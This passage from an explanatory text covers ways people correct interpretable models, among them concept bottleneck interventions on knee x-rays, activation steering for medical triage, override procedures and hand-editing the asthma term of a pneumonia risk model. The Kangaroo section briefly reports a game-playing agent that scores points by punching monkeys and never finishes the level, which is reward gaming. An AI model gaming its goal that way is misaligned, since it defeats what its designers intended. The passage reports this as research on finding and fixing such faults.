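The model labels a knee "severe" when the probability is 0.5 or more. For one x-ray, the network detects bone spurs and calcification but no narrowing. The sum is −3.0 + 1.2 + 0.4 = −1.4, which gives a probability of 0.198, so the model labels the knee "not severe". The radiologist sees that the joint space is narrow and changes the narrowing concept to yes. The sum becomes 1.0, the probability rises to 0.731, and the label changes to "severe".

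Koh and colleagues introduced this kind of correction in 2020 and tested it on a collection of 36,369 knee x-rays. Their model graded arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, with a root mean square error (a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors) of just over 0.4. When they replaced two of its ten predicted concepts with the correct values, the error fell to about 0.3.

The correct values came from labels already in the dataset, mostly from a single radiologist, not from a radiologist correcting the model live. The researchers corrected the concepts in the same order for every patient. They saw the result as a hint that a radiologist and the model together might outperform either alone, but said only studies with people could establish this.

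The training method also affected how well correction worked. In one version, training heavily favoured accurate grades over accurate concepts, and correcting the concepts made the grades slightly worse. In another, the second part of the model learned from true concepts instead of the network's predictions. This version was slightly less accurate than the alternatives before correction, but the most accurate once all ten concepts were right. A hospital that expects radiologists to correct concepts should therefore compare models both before and after correction.

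### Which concept to check first

A radiologist may have time to check only one or two concepts. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) compares several rules for choosing them. One rule picks the concept for which the network's prediction is least certain. Another picks the concept with the largest expected effect on the final answer, which depends on how likely the network is to be wrong about the concept and how much correcting it would change the answer.

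The two rules disagree about the knee in the example. Suppose the network gives these probabilities:

| Concept | Probability that it is present | Probability of severe arthritis if the reviewer reverses the concept | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone spurs | 0.90 | 0.069 | 0.10 × 0.129 = 0.013 |
| Narrow joint space | 0.35 | 0.731 | 0.35 × 0.533 = 0.187 |
| Calcification | 0.52 | 0.142 | 0.48 × 0.056 = 0.027 |

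The network's prediction is least certain for calcification, but reversing it leaves the label at "not severe". Narrowing has by far the largest expected effect and is the only concept that could change the label by itself.

A hospital could also use one fixed order for every patient, which is simple and can work well. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy on a dataset of faces after a simulated user corrected only 3 of 40 concepts in a fixed order. But with a fixed order, the radiologist checks the joint space even when the network has predicted it correctly with 99% confidence. In *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), an order that accounted for the current predictions needed fewer corrections than one based on fixed importance. That test included only cases the model had got wrong, which a reviewer can't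 pick out in advance.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* tests an information-gain rule, which picks the concept whose true value should most reduce uncertainty about the final answer. It also tests correcting concepts in random order, to separate the benefit of choosing concepts well from the model's ability to use corrections.

Reviewers make mistakes, which affect how many concepts they should check. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) trained models to sort cartoon robots into two types by their body parts. They then simulated a perfect reviewer and one who was right about each concept 80% of the time. Both started with the concepts most likely to change the answer.

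| Concepts the reviewer could correct | Accuracy with a perfect reviewer | Accuracy with a reviewer who is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Up to one | 91.8% | 88.6% |
| Up to three | 91.8% | 86.6% |
| All | 92.0% | 86.0% |

The perfect reviewer got nearly all of its improvement from the first check. The imperfect reviewer did best by stopping after that check, because further checks replaced too many correct values with wrong ones. With one check, it did slightly better than an opaque network, which scored 88% on the same task, but with extra checks it did worse.

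Reviewers with similar average accuracy can improve decisions by different amounts. A language model and a simulated expert were each right about 80% of the time, but the language model achieved only 11% of the perfect reviewer's gain, compared with 42% for the simulated expert. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

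Correcting a concept can also make a model less accurate if the model has been using more than the concept. In one of these experiments, software had labelled the concepts, and the model relied on extra information in its exact scores (the leakage described earlier). Its accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6% after a perfect reviewer corrected every concept. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that models that depend fully on their concepts gain more from right corrections but also lose more from wrong ones.

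A reviewer can correct only the concepts on the model's list. In another version of the robot task, 40% of the test robots had a type of foot that was missing from that list. With every listed concept corrected, the model's decisions were correct for 77% of these robots and 92% of the rest. A reviewer who notices an unlisted feature has to override the decision instead.

### How people use concept correction

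*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with a total of 705 participants, who made the corrections themselves. In one study, each participant judged whether ten emails were fraudulent. In the other, each sorted ten photographs of sparrows into two species. The AI was right about eight of the ten in each study.

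| Help from the AI | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and six concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Letting people change concepts added almost nothing to average accuracy, and about a third of those who could change them never did. In the sparrow study, those who did reached 86% accuracy, significantly better than people who saw only the AI's answer, though they may have been more careful participants. The same comparison showed no benefit for emails. Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts need to be easy to identify, and it's harder to agree on whether an email creates "time pressure" than on whether a sparrow has a striped chest.

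People were more likely to change wrong concepts than right ones, but they left most of the wrong ones unchanged. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports a small study in which 12 doctors and trainees each diagnosed ten skin images with a model's help. Seven of them changed the model's concepts, 93 times in total. Nearly half of these changes looked like experiments to see how the model would respond, and only 14 changed its answer. The changes often made the concepts more accurate. But even though all the participants had dermatology experience, those who made changes were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who made none.

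The group was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Furby and colleagues think the model weighted the features differently than the doctors did, so a correction that seemed important to a doctor could have little effect on the diagnosis. If a doctor has corrected every wrong concept and still disagrees with the answer, the doctor disagrees with the rule and has to decide whether to override the answer.

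### Correcting a model that people only partly understand

A large language model has no short list of concepts through which every decision must pass. Researchers can find patterns in its activations associated with ideas such as "emergency" and change them while the model runs, a technique called steering. Steering resembles correcting a concept, but the rest of the network remains unreadable and may respond unpredictably.

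*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering could correct mistakes in medical triage. Physicians judged that 144 of the 400 written cases contained a hazard and the other 256 were benign. Steerling-8B, a language model with 33,732 named medical concepts, detected 51 of the hazards. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, detected 65.

Qwen's activations contained much more information than its answers used. A simple classifier trained on them separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues tried four methods of turning internal information into better answers:

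- Concept steering set the 20 Steerling concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard to chosen values.
- Sparse autoencoder steering used a second network to split Qwen's activations into separate features, then fixed the 20 features most closely linked to hazards at the levels typical of hazards Qwen had caught.
- Activation patching calculated the average difference between Qwen's activations for hazards it caught and hazards it missed, then added this difference at one layer of the network.
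- Truthfulness separator vector steering added the same kind of difference at a neighbouring layer, which the researchers chose because the classifier worked best there.

Each method could fix a missed hazard or make the model miss one it had caught. The table shows the concept setting that the researchers highlighted and the strongest versions of the last two methods. The figures for concept steering come from the 200 cases that a physician wrote.

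| Method | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Concept steering | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Same change to random concepts, for comparison | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Sparse autoencoder steering | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Truthfulness separator vector | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

The 17 fixes from concept steering came from turning the hazard concepts off. If those concepts had driven the answers, this should have made the model miss more hazards. Changing random concepts had a similar effect, so the intervention probably just disturbed the model. Almost all of Steerling's concept activations were close to zero, and Basu and colleagues conclude that the concepts contributed very little to its answers. A doctor could read the concepts' names but would have no useful way to correct a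 decision by changing them.

The last two methods did better, but only at high strength. At a lower, standard strength, activation patching fixed six missed hazards and lost six correct detections, and the separator vector fixed five and lost five. The researchers calculated the separator vector from the same 144 hazardous cases they tested it on, so it may do less well on new patients. The table counts only hazardous cases, so a method that made the model call every case urgent would score perfectly. To judge whether a method is useful, a hospital would also need to know how many new false alarms it caused among the 256 benign cases.

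The study probably overstates how many hazards the models missed. Basu and colleagues classified the answers by searching for emergency keywords, and a better search raised Qwen's measured detection rate from 45% to 73%. Both models were also small, and larger ones might respond differently. Even so, the results give hospitals no reason to rely on steering to correct triage decisions. The researchers suggest instead using the classifier to flag doubtful cases for human review. A doctor reviewing a flagged case can then override the answer without changing the model's internals.

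Simulated corrections to a concept model for photographs worked much better. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that the corrections fixed 41% of the wrong answers on a large image dataset and changed only 2.7% of the right ones. They used recorded labels of the concepts in each image, so the results show what correction can achieve when the reviewer has that information.

People may also steer a model better when they can try several changes to one case. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) observed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers using CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one task, words printed on a picture misled the model. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted the predicted job towards a lower-status one. Participants could see which internal components had contributed to a prediction and turn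 each one up or down.

All eight participants corrected both errors, usually by turning down a component they suspected. One fixed the first error after four attempts without recognising what was wrong. This was possible partly because the screen showed the correct label, so participants knew when to stop. A doctor has no such label and might keep adjusting the model until it gave the answer they already expected, then mistake this for confirmation.

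The errors were also easy to see in the pictures, and the researchers caution that the perfect success rate may not carry over to subtler faults. Several participants worried that a change might have side effects or fail on other images. Lee and colleagues describe similar problems in steering more generally: changing one feature can affect several behaviours, a change that works on one input may fail on a similar one, and several features may appear to cause the same behaviour. Steering can help an engineer investigate why a model failed, but a reviewer who already knows the right answer for one case can enter it directly.

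### How much freedom to give the reviewer

An organisation can require reviewers to accept the system's output, let them adjust it within limits, or let them change it freely. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its predictions, even slightly, and that they made better predictions as a result. Participants received no information about how the algorithm worked, so the study does not show whether people would still want this control if they could see the algorithm's reasoning.

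Bohlen and colleagues investigated that question in their August 2025 bicycle-rental experiment, described earlier for its comparison of visible and hidden curves. They also varied how far their 280 participants could change the additive model's predictions. One group could either use the predictions unchanged or do without the model. A second could either change each prediction by up to 50 bicycles or do without the model. The third saw every prediction and could change it freely. The table shows each group's average error in bicycles.

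| Freedom to adjust | Model's curves visible | Model's curves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 121.6 | 137.0 |
| Up to 50 bicycles | 105.8 | 113.4 |
| Unlimited | 96.6 | 102.7 |

When people couldn't adjust the model, 51% chose to use it, compared with 74% when they could make limited changes. People who could adjust the predictions also made significantly smaller errors than those who couldn't, but errors did not differ significantly between limited and unlimited adjustment. Being able to adjust the predictions helped about as much whether or not people could see the curves, so seeing the model's reasoning didn't remove the wish for control.

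Freedom to adjust the model's predictions helped largely by persuading more people to use the model, since those who chose to do without it never saw its predictions. The adjustments themselves did not necessarily improve the predictions. The model's own average error was about 80 bicycles, lower than any group's. Still, 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of those had access to its predictions.

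The experiment therefore supports giving people some control when they would otherwise ignore a useful system. The argument for this is weaker in a hospital that already requires doctors to consult the score. A limit on the size of changes suits a forecast better than a yes-or-no decision. If doctors could move the pneumonia score by at most 0.05, they could raise a score of 0.168 only to 0.218, and the patient would still go home. The limit blocks the large corrections that a serious error requires and allows only small ones, which may not change the decision.

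For the pneumonia model, a limit that varies with the type of correction would be better. Doctors could fix inputs freely as long as they cited the source, so that a colleague could check each fix. They could also override the model freely to admit a patient, but overriding it to send a patient home would be subject to stricter conditions.

### What an override procedure needs

The doctor on duty needs the authority to make an override take effect. If the program accepts a comment but still issues the discharge, the doctor has only registered an objection. The hospital can divide this authority according to the possible harm, as Allegheny County did when it required a supervisor's approval to override the highest-risk label. It then needs someone on duty at night who can approve an override.

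The hospital also has to decide what happens to the patient while a decision is under review. For the pneumonia model, requiring a doctor's signature before discharge is the safer default, because waiting occupies a bed for a few more hours, whereas an automatic discharge may be hard to reverse.

A system can leave people fewer questions to answer by referring only uncertain cases to them. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this with a concept model that checked whether completed Sudoku grids met the 27 conditions for validity. The model left a grid undecided unless it could maintain 99% accuracy on the grids it decided. When the grids were clearly legible, it decided 80% of them without help. The share rose to 84% when a simulated person verified up to three conditions on each undecided grid.

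Verifying every condition raised the share to 88.5%, but it was estimated to save less work than verifying three, after subtracting the effort of checking. Some grids remained undecided even after every check, so a procedure in which reviewers supply specific facts still needs a default for cases those facts don't settle.

For each override, the log should contain the system's original output, the new decision, the doctor's name, the time, and the reason and evidence for the change. It should also name the type of fault, so that the hospital can see, for example, how many doctors have reported the asthma term and consider changing the rule. Sterz and colleagues warned that long forms can discourage people from overriding a bad decision, so a choice from a short list and one sentence of explanation will usually be enough.

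A second person should examine overrides that could do serious harm. In the earlier example, a doctor reviewed 1,000 decisions, correctly overrode 40 and wrongly overrode 45, which raised the error rate from 10% to 10.5%. If a colleague examines those 85 overrides and blocks 70% of the wrong ones but also 10% of the right ones, an average of 36 good overrides and 13.5 bad ones remain. That leaves 100 − 36 + 13.5 = 77.5 errors, or about 7.8% of all decisions, and the colleague has to review only 85 of the 1,000 cases.

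These blocking rates are invented, and a colleague who approves everything would leave the error rate at 10.5%. The colleague should therefore assess the patient before reading the first doctor's conclusion. The hospital also has to prevent this second assessment from delaying urgent care. An override that admits a patient can take effect immediately and be reviewed the next morning, while an override that sends a patient home waits until the colleague agrees.

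## Changing the decision rule and testing the change

An override corrects the decision for one patient and leaves the rule unchanged. Suppose that in one year the pneumonia model would send home 30 patients over 65 with asthma and low blood pressure, and doctors override it for 24 of them. The other six go home. Editing the rule would change the decision for all 30, so it makes sense when the same fault keeps recurring and the hospital can identify it. A log of overrides helps the hospital notice recurring faults and identify them.

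### Finding the faulty term in the override log

Here is an invented log for a year in which the hospital saw 2,000 patients with pneumonia and the model chose to send 1,800 of them home:

| Patients the model would send home | Number | Overrides | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, over 65, low blood pressure | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| Asthma, low blood pressure | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Asthma, over 65 | 90 | 4 | 4% |
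| Asthma only | 60 | 1 | 2% |
| No asthma | 1,600 | 34 | 2% |

The share of discharges that doctors rejected in each patient group is more useful than a simple count of overrides, which would be misleading because patients without asthma account for more than half of the 64. Doctors rejected 80% of the discharges for older patients with asthma and low blood pressure. The model already admits patients who match them in everything except asthma, so the asthma term is the most likely reason it discharges them.

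The reasons doctors recorded can confirm this or suggest a different problem. If doctors wrote in most of the 24 overrides that the patient lives alone, the formula is missing that input, and deleting the asthma term wouldn't add it. If doctors often override discharges for all kinds of patients with scores just under 0.25, the threshold may be too high.

A cluster of overrides is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the rule is wrong. Most of the bail judges described earlier did worse than their scoring system when they overrode it, so changing the system to match their overrides would have made it worse. A term that nobody overrides may also be wrong, because doctors who use a formula for long enough can absorb its assumptions. Someone therefore needs to review the whole formula from time to time, whatever the override log contains.

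### What the pneumonia models learned about asthma

Researchers on the real pneumonia project found the asthma problem by reading a model's rules before any patient's care depended on them. According to Caruana and colleagues, neural networks predicted most accurately which patients would die, with one network reaching an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method produced readable rules, one of which assigned patients with asthma a lower risk of death than other patients.

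The rule described the records correctly because hospitals had usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. Caruana (2017) notes in *Transparent ML* that these patients also tended to seek care sooner. The rule therefore reflected the risk for people with asthma who received intensive care, but the project team wanted to use it to decide who could stay at home. *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (2016) uses this case to illustrate the general problem that a model trained on past records can't account for how its own use will change treatment.

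The researchers could have fixed the asthma problem in the neural network, for example by retraining it without asthma patients. They rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant patients had also received aggressive treatment, for instance, the network might have recommended sending them home. They chose logistic regression instead, which had the same asthma fault but allowed them to correct the weight by hand.

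Later work supports their caution and shows that reading one model is an unreliable way to find the faults in another. Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 14,199 patients from the project, of whom 10.86% had died. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected that earlier or more aggressive care explained those patterns too. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, adds that the 1990s network had probably learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody knew at the time because the rule-based method had produced no rules about either condition.

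### Removing the term from the example

For the patient in the running example, removing the −0.7 for asthma raises the sum from −1.6 to −0.9 and the probability from 0.168 to 0.289. This is above the threshold of 0.25, so the hospital now admits the patient. The table shows what the edit does to all four kinds of patient with asthma:

| Patient with asthma | Score before | Score after | Decision after the edit |
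|---|---|---|---|
| No other risk factor | 0.024 | 0.047 | Home, as before |
| Over 65 | 0.057 | 0.109 | Home, as before |
| Low blood pressure | 0.076 | 0.142 | Home, as before |
| Over 65 and low blood pressure | 0.168 | 0.289 | Admit |

Setting the term to zero assumes that asthma makes no difference to the risk. Caruana and colleagues also suggest redrawing it as positive, since asthma probably makes untreated pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital may not know how large the term should be, but it can work out when the size matters. A probability of 0.25 is a log-odds of −1.10. The older patient with low blood pressure reaches that value if the asthma term is above −0.20, because −0.9 − 0.20 = −1.10. A younger patient with asthma and low blood pressure starts from −1.8 and reaches it only if the term is above 0.70. Any value between −0.20 and 0.70 leads to the same decisions as zero,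 so the doctors only have to judge whether the true effect lies in that range.

Deleting a term can have a slightly different effect in real software. Caruana and colleagues centre each term, making its average contribution across the training patients zero, so that deleting one doesn't bias the average prediction. If 10% of patients have asthma, the −0.7 term becomes −0.63 for them and +0.07 for everyone else, and the starting value becomes −3.07. Deleting the term then gives the example patient a score of 0.275 instead of 0.289. It also slightly lowers the score of every patient without asthma, which an editor might not expect.

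### Why a correct edit can lower measured accuracy

Suppose the hospital tests the edit on 1,000 past patients who had all three features. All of them received intensive care, and 168 died. The original model predicts 168 deaths and the edited model predicts 289, so the edited model looks worse, with an average squared error of 0.154 compared with 0.140. The result is even more misleading if the hospital counts a discharge as correct when the patient survived and an admission as correct when the patient died, because the original model is then correct for 832 patients and the edited model for only 168.

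Now suppose that 350 of them would have died if they had stayed at home. The edited model's estimate is closer to this figure, which is what matters for deciding whom to admit. But the hospital can't get the figure from its records, because none of these patients stayed at home. Testing the model on patients left out of the training data doesn't help, since they received the same intensive care.

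Overall accuracy may also barely change when an edit matters greatly to a few patients. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) worked with a physician to edit an additive model trained on the same pneumonia data. The model predicted about the same risk for patients over 100 as for people 30 years younger, perhaps because the data included so few patients over 100. The team raised the predicted risk for these patients to match that of slightly younger ones, and accuracy fell by 0.0004 across a sample of 5,000. The edit affected only 28 patients, and the model now wrongly classified two more of them as high-risk. Wang and colleagues treat accuracy on past data as secondary and argue that an edited model needs testing in its intended use.

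For the asthma edit, the hospital needs evidence about how people with asthma fare without intensive care. It could use a model that accounts for the level of care each patient received. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) points out that such a model may learn that asthma raises the risk of death. But the records must include some asthma patients who received ordinary care, and those patients may have been the least ill. *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* (2026) warns that nobody can use such records to rule out a hidden factor that affected both the treatment and the outcome.

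A trial that randomly withheld intensive care would usually be unethical. The hospital could instead relabel the asthma patients in the data as deaths to reflect the care they needed, but Caruana and colleagues object that this confuses care with death. Often the best available evidence is the judgement of doctors who review individual cases without knowing the outcomes, and whatever the hospital can learn from patients who received less care.

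People may blame the data whenever an edit lowers accuracy. To prevent this, the hospital can require the editor to name the distortion in the data and show that it exists. Here, the editor claims that patients with asthma received more intensive care than other patients, which the hospital can check by counting how many in each group received it. If patients with asthma received the same care as everyone else, the explanation is wrong, and the hospital should take the fall in accuracy seriously.

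### A shortcut in Pong

Researchers can change a video game to test an edit to a decision rule, whereas a hospital can't withhold treatment to test one. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* to find and correct a fault in a program that plays Pong, a game in which two players move paddles up and down to return a ball.

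Their agent lists the objects on the screen with their positions, calculates relations between them (such as the vertical distance between two objects), and uses a decision tree to choose a move. To make the tree, the researchers first trained a small neural network by trial and error over 20 million frames of play, then fitted a tree to imitate it. They took the object positions from the game's memory instead of a vision system. In a separate test with simulated detection errors, versions of the agent that used a neural network instead of a tree learned about as well as before in all but one of the games.

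The tree showed that the agent chose its moves mainly from the distance between its own paddle and its opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay, and the correlation between the heights of that paddle and the ball was 0.996. The researchers also had conventional agents that played from the screen image. Maps of the important parts of the image highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, both kinds of agent did no better than random play.

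To correct the readable agent, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from its list of objects, so it had to learn without the opponent's position.

| Agent | Score in the ordinary game | Play with the opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional neural network | 16.4 | About random |
| Readable agent before the correction | 17.2 | About random |
| Readable agent after the correction | 17.5 | Able to play |

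For comparison, random play scores −20.7 in the ordinary game, and a human player scores 14.6. The difference between 17.2 and 17.5 is much smaller than the variation between runs, so nobody could have detected the fault or the repair from scores in the ordinary game. The correction also removed a few other inputs, such as colours, but their removal is unlikely to explain why the agent could play against a hidden opponent.

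In another game, Kangaroo, the fault was in the goal. The player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. The readable agent learned to punch monkeys and scored 2,777, close to the human score of 3,035, without finishing the level. The researchers added a reward for moving towards the baby, and the agent then completed the level and scored 4,050. The asthma problem is also partly a fault in the goal, because predicting who died under past care is different from deciding who needs care.

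### Editing an additive model by hand

Wang and colleagues made their pneumonia edits with GAM Changer, a tool that displays each curve in an additive model and lets people change it. Users can drag part of a curve up or down, flatten it, replace it with a straight line, force it to keep rising or delete it. The team deleted the asthma term.

They also edited a model, built from the records of 26,564 patients, that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its risk curve for temperature dipped slightly between 103 and 104°F, so a child with a higher fever could get a lower risk score. The physician flattened the dip, suspecting that doctors had delayed treatment while they waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician also changed the curve for breathing rate just enough to stop the risk from falling as breathing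 got faster. A straight line would have been simpler, but it would have erased a plateau that fits children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis.

Some of these edits depend on values as well as medical facts. The physician kept a high risk score for implausible blood pressure readings, preferring a false alarm to a missed case of sepsis. Wang and colleagues note that false alarms are the greater danger in prostate cancer screening, so a doctor might edit the same kind of pattern differently there.

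An opaque model can contain the same faults but has no curve to edit. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2021) found in *GAM Changer*, an earlier paper on the tool, that two opaque models also gave pneumonia patients aged over 100 a suspiciously low risk. Their AUROCs were 0.850 and 0.845, compared with 0.853 for the additive model, so a hospital would have gained no accuracy by choosing either.

Seven data scientists tried the tool on a model of loan repayment, in sessions of about an hour. They rated it 6.14 out of 7 for ease of use, and all seven gave it the top score for enjoyment. But they disagreed about what to change. The model gave lower scores to applicants with very little debt, and five participants thought this made sense because such people may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one of them because they thought the model shouldn't penalize people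 for having no debt. One participant worried that "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". The study didn't measure whether anyone's edits led to better decisions.

### Writing rules with an AI's help

People can also write a decision tree themselves or edit one together with an AI. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches in a user study with 43 participants recruited at a university. The participants worked with models that predicted people's incomes, house prices and heart disease. One group could only read the AI's decision tree, another wrote and edited a tree without help, and the third used CoExplain, a program that suggests changes to a person's tree.

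CoExplain converts the tree into an equivalent neural network, trains the network on data, and fits a new tree to the result. A user can let it adjust only the thresholds, such as the age at which a rule applies, or let it reorganise the whole tree. Sliders control how far the new tree may differ from the old one.

The researchers created a disagreement between the participants and the AI by training the AI on one part of each dataset and giving participants a guideline based on another part. They then tested each final model on both parts.

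| Group | Accuracy on the AI's original data | Accuracy on the guideline's data | Average editing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | 78.9% | 49.5% | None |
| Wrote rules alone | 59.8% | 71.4% | 7.2 minutes |
| Edited with CoExplain | 69.9% | 75.7% | 3.4 minutes |

Editing made the models fit the guideline's data better and the original data worse. The benefit for the guideline's data varied between tasks, and the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Participants also had the guideline in front of them, so the study shows that people can put a known rule into a model, but it does not show that they can tell when their rule is better. If a hospital's doctors wanted to replace a learned rule with their own, the hospital would still have to find out which rule was right.

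Editing more clearly improved people's understanding. In the heart disease task, people who had only read the tree correctly predicted 60.5% of the AI's answers when the tree was hidden. People who had written their own rules predicted 89.2% correctly, and people who had used CoExplain predicted 84.4%. This makes sense, because people remember rules they have written. But editing also meant that they were predicting different models from the ones the reading group saw.

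CoExplain isn't fully inspectable, because its final decisions come from the neural network, and the displayed tree agreed with the network in only about 97% of cases. Participants also accepted about 90% of its suggested edits. Chen and colleagues recognise that people may defer too much to such suggestions, in which case the AI could gradually replace the knowledge those people were supposed to add.

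### Adding exceptions and retraining

An expert who doesn't want to rewrite a model can add exceptions to it. For the pneumonia model, one exception might be to admit anyone with asthma and low blood pressure, whatever their score. Such an exception is easy to understand and remove. However, it also admits younger patients with both conditions, who would still go home if the hospital only deleted the asthma term. A long list of exceptions can become hard to follow, especially if two of them conflict.

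*Augmenting Intelligence* (Krukrubo, Odede and Olusegun, 2025) combined expert rules with learned ones to predict which customers would leave a company. The automated method mostly found reasons why customers stayed, so the researchers added expert rules about why they left, such as late payments. The system scored 75.15% with no expert rules, 90.05% with three and 94.00% with four. A system based on eight expert rules alone scored 92.90%.

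These scores count an answer as correct only if both the prediction and its explanation are right. The expert rules helped define the explanations, so the gain doesn't come only from better predictions. The results come from one demonstration dataset, and there was no user study. Krukrubo and colleagues used the rules to train a support vector classifier, which then made the decisions, so a person couldn't reproduce those decisions by reading the rules alone. Asking experts for a few important exceptions is still useful, but a hospital that wanted an inspectable system would have to apply the exceptions directly.

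Retraining with feedback on explanations works for opaque models too. Teso, Alkan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning*, describe a classifier that mistakes a husky for a wolf because there is snow in the background. A person marks the snow as irrelevant. A method called CAIPI then makes copies of the picture with the marked pixels randomised, labels them all "husky" and retrains the model on them. Other methods add a penalty during training:

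total loss = prediction error + λ × importance of the marked inputs

Here λ sets how strongly training discourages the model from using those inputs. Giving this kind of feedback can be quicker than labelling many new cases, but the person can't see exactly what the retrained model will do.

Retraining can also bring back a removed effect. Suppose the pneumonia records include inhaler prescriptions, which most patients with asthma have. If the hospital deletes the asthma input and retrains, the model may learn a new term of −0.5 for inhalers. The patient in the example then scores −0.9 − 0.5 = −1.4, a probability of 0.198, and goes home again. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing an input and retraining can change the curves for correlated inputs. The real pneumonia data included wheezing and chronic lung disease, which could each take over part of the asthma effect. Setting the asthma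 term to zero without retraining leaves the other terms unchanged, although some may already carry part of the same effect.

| Method | What the person changes | Whether they can see the full effect in advance | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an additive model | One term or curve | Yes | Correlated terms still carry the old effect |
| Writing or co-editing rules | Part or all of a decision tree | Yes, if the tree itself makes the decisions | The new rules fit the person's beliefs but not the patients |
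| Adding exceptions | Decisions for a few named groups | Yes, if the exceptions apply directly | Exceptions accumulate and conflict |
| Retraining with feedback | Which inputs the model should ignore | No | The model finds a substitute for the ignored input |

When a fault is in a single known term, editing the additive model is the best choice because the hospital can calculate every consequence before the edit affects any patient. Retraining makes more sense when the model is opaque or the fault involves many terms.

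### Testing an edit before and after release

Before editing the rule, the hospital should save the old version and write down why it is making the edit and which decisions it expects to change. It can then run both versions on past patients and list every decision that flips. In the invented log, deleting the asthma term should flip exactly 30 decisions a year, all for patients over 65 with asthma and low blood pressure. If the list includes anyone else, someone has made a mistake in the edit or misunderstood the model.

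Doctors who didn't propose the edit should then judge the flipped cases, or a random sample if there are too many. They should see each patient's file as it stood when the decision was due, without either version's decision or the outcome, since the outcome depends on the treatment the patient received. Mixing in some cases that didn't flip makes it harder for them to guess what the edit was for. If a wrongful discharge does ten times the harm of an unnecessary admission, as in the earlier example, then counting only those two harms, an edit that admits more patients is worthwhile if more than one in 11 of them needed a bed, and an edit that sends more patients home is worthwhile only if more than ten in 11 of them didn't.

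Even if doctors agree with all 30 flips, the sample is so small that the true share of bad ones could be as high as 10%, at the 95% confidence level. The hospital can find more cases by going back over more years of records.

The hospital also has to check which patients an edit affects. GAM Changer compares those patients with all patients and ranks the inputs by how much the two groups differ. When Wang and colleagues raised the predicted risk for patients over 100, the comparison showed that most of the affected patients were women. An error in that edit would fall mainly on women, though this doesn't make the edit unfair. The same list can show inputs correlated with asthma, such as inhaler prescriptions. The hospital should look for negative terms among them, and after any retraining it should check again whether patients with asthma get lower scores than otherwise similar patients.

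The hospital can then release the edited model in stages. The model first runs silently beside the old one, and staff compare their decisions each day. Next, one department uses it, and then the whole hospital. With only 30 flips a year, a month's trial would include two or three affected patients, far too few to measure a change in deaths. The trial can still reveal a faulty installation, a surge in admissions or a kind of patient who was missing from the old records. The hospital should decide beforehand which of these findings would stop the release. It may also need a regulator's approval to change medical software, while a company that operates driverless cars may have to issue a recall, as Waymo has done.

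To be able to undo a change, the hospital should keep a record of its edits as well as a copy of the old formula. GAM Changer saves every edit with its time and a note about the reason, so users can return to any earlier version. The hospital should also record which version decided each case, so that if an edit turns out to be wrong, staff can find the patients who were sent home because of it and call them. Doctors need to know about the change too, because those who have learned to distrust every low score for a patient with asthma may keep correcting a fault that no longer exists. Teso and colleagues add that people may stop giving feedback if a system ignores it, which is a good reason to tell the doctors who reported the asthma term what happened to their reports.

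A successful edit can also disappear the next time the hospital retrains the model. Once the hospital admits more patients with asthma, more of them will receive good care and survive. The new records will again link asthma with a low risk of death, and a model trained on them may again learn a negative term for asthma. The hospital therefore has to reapply and test the edit after every retraining.

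## Correction and explanation in healthcare

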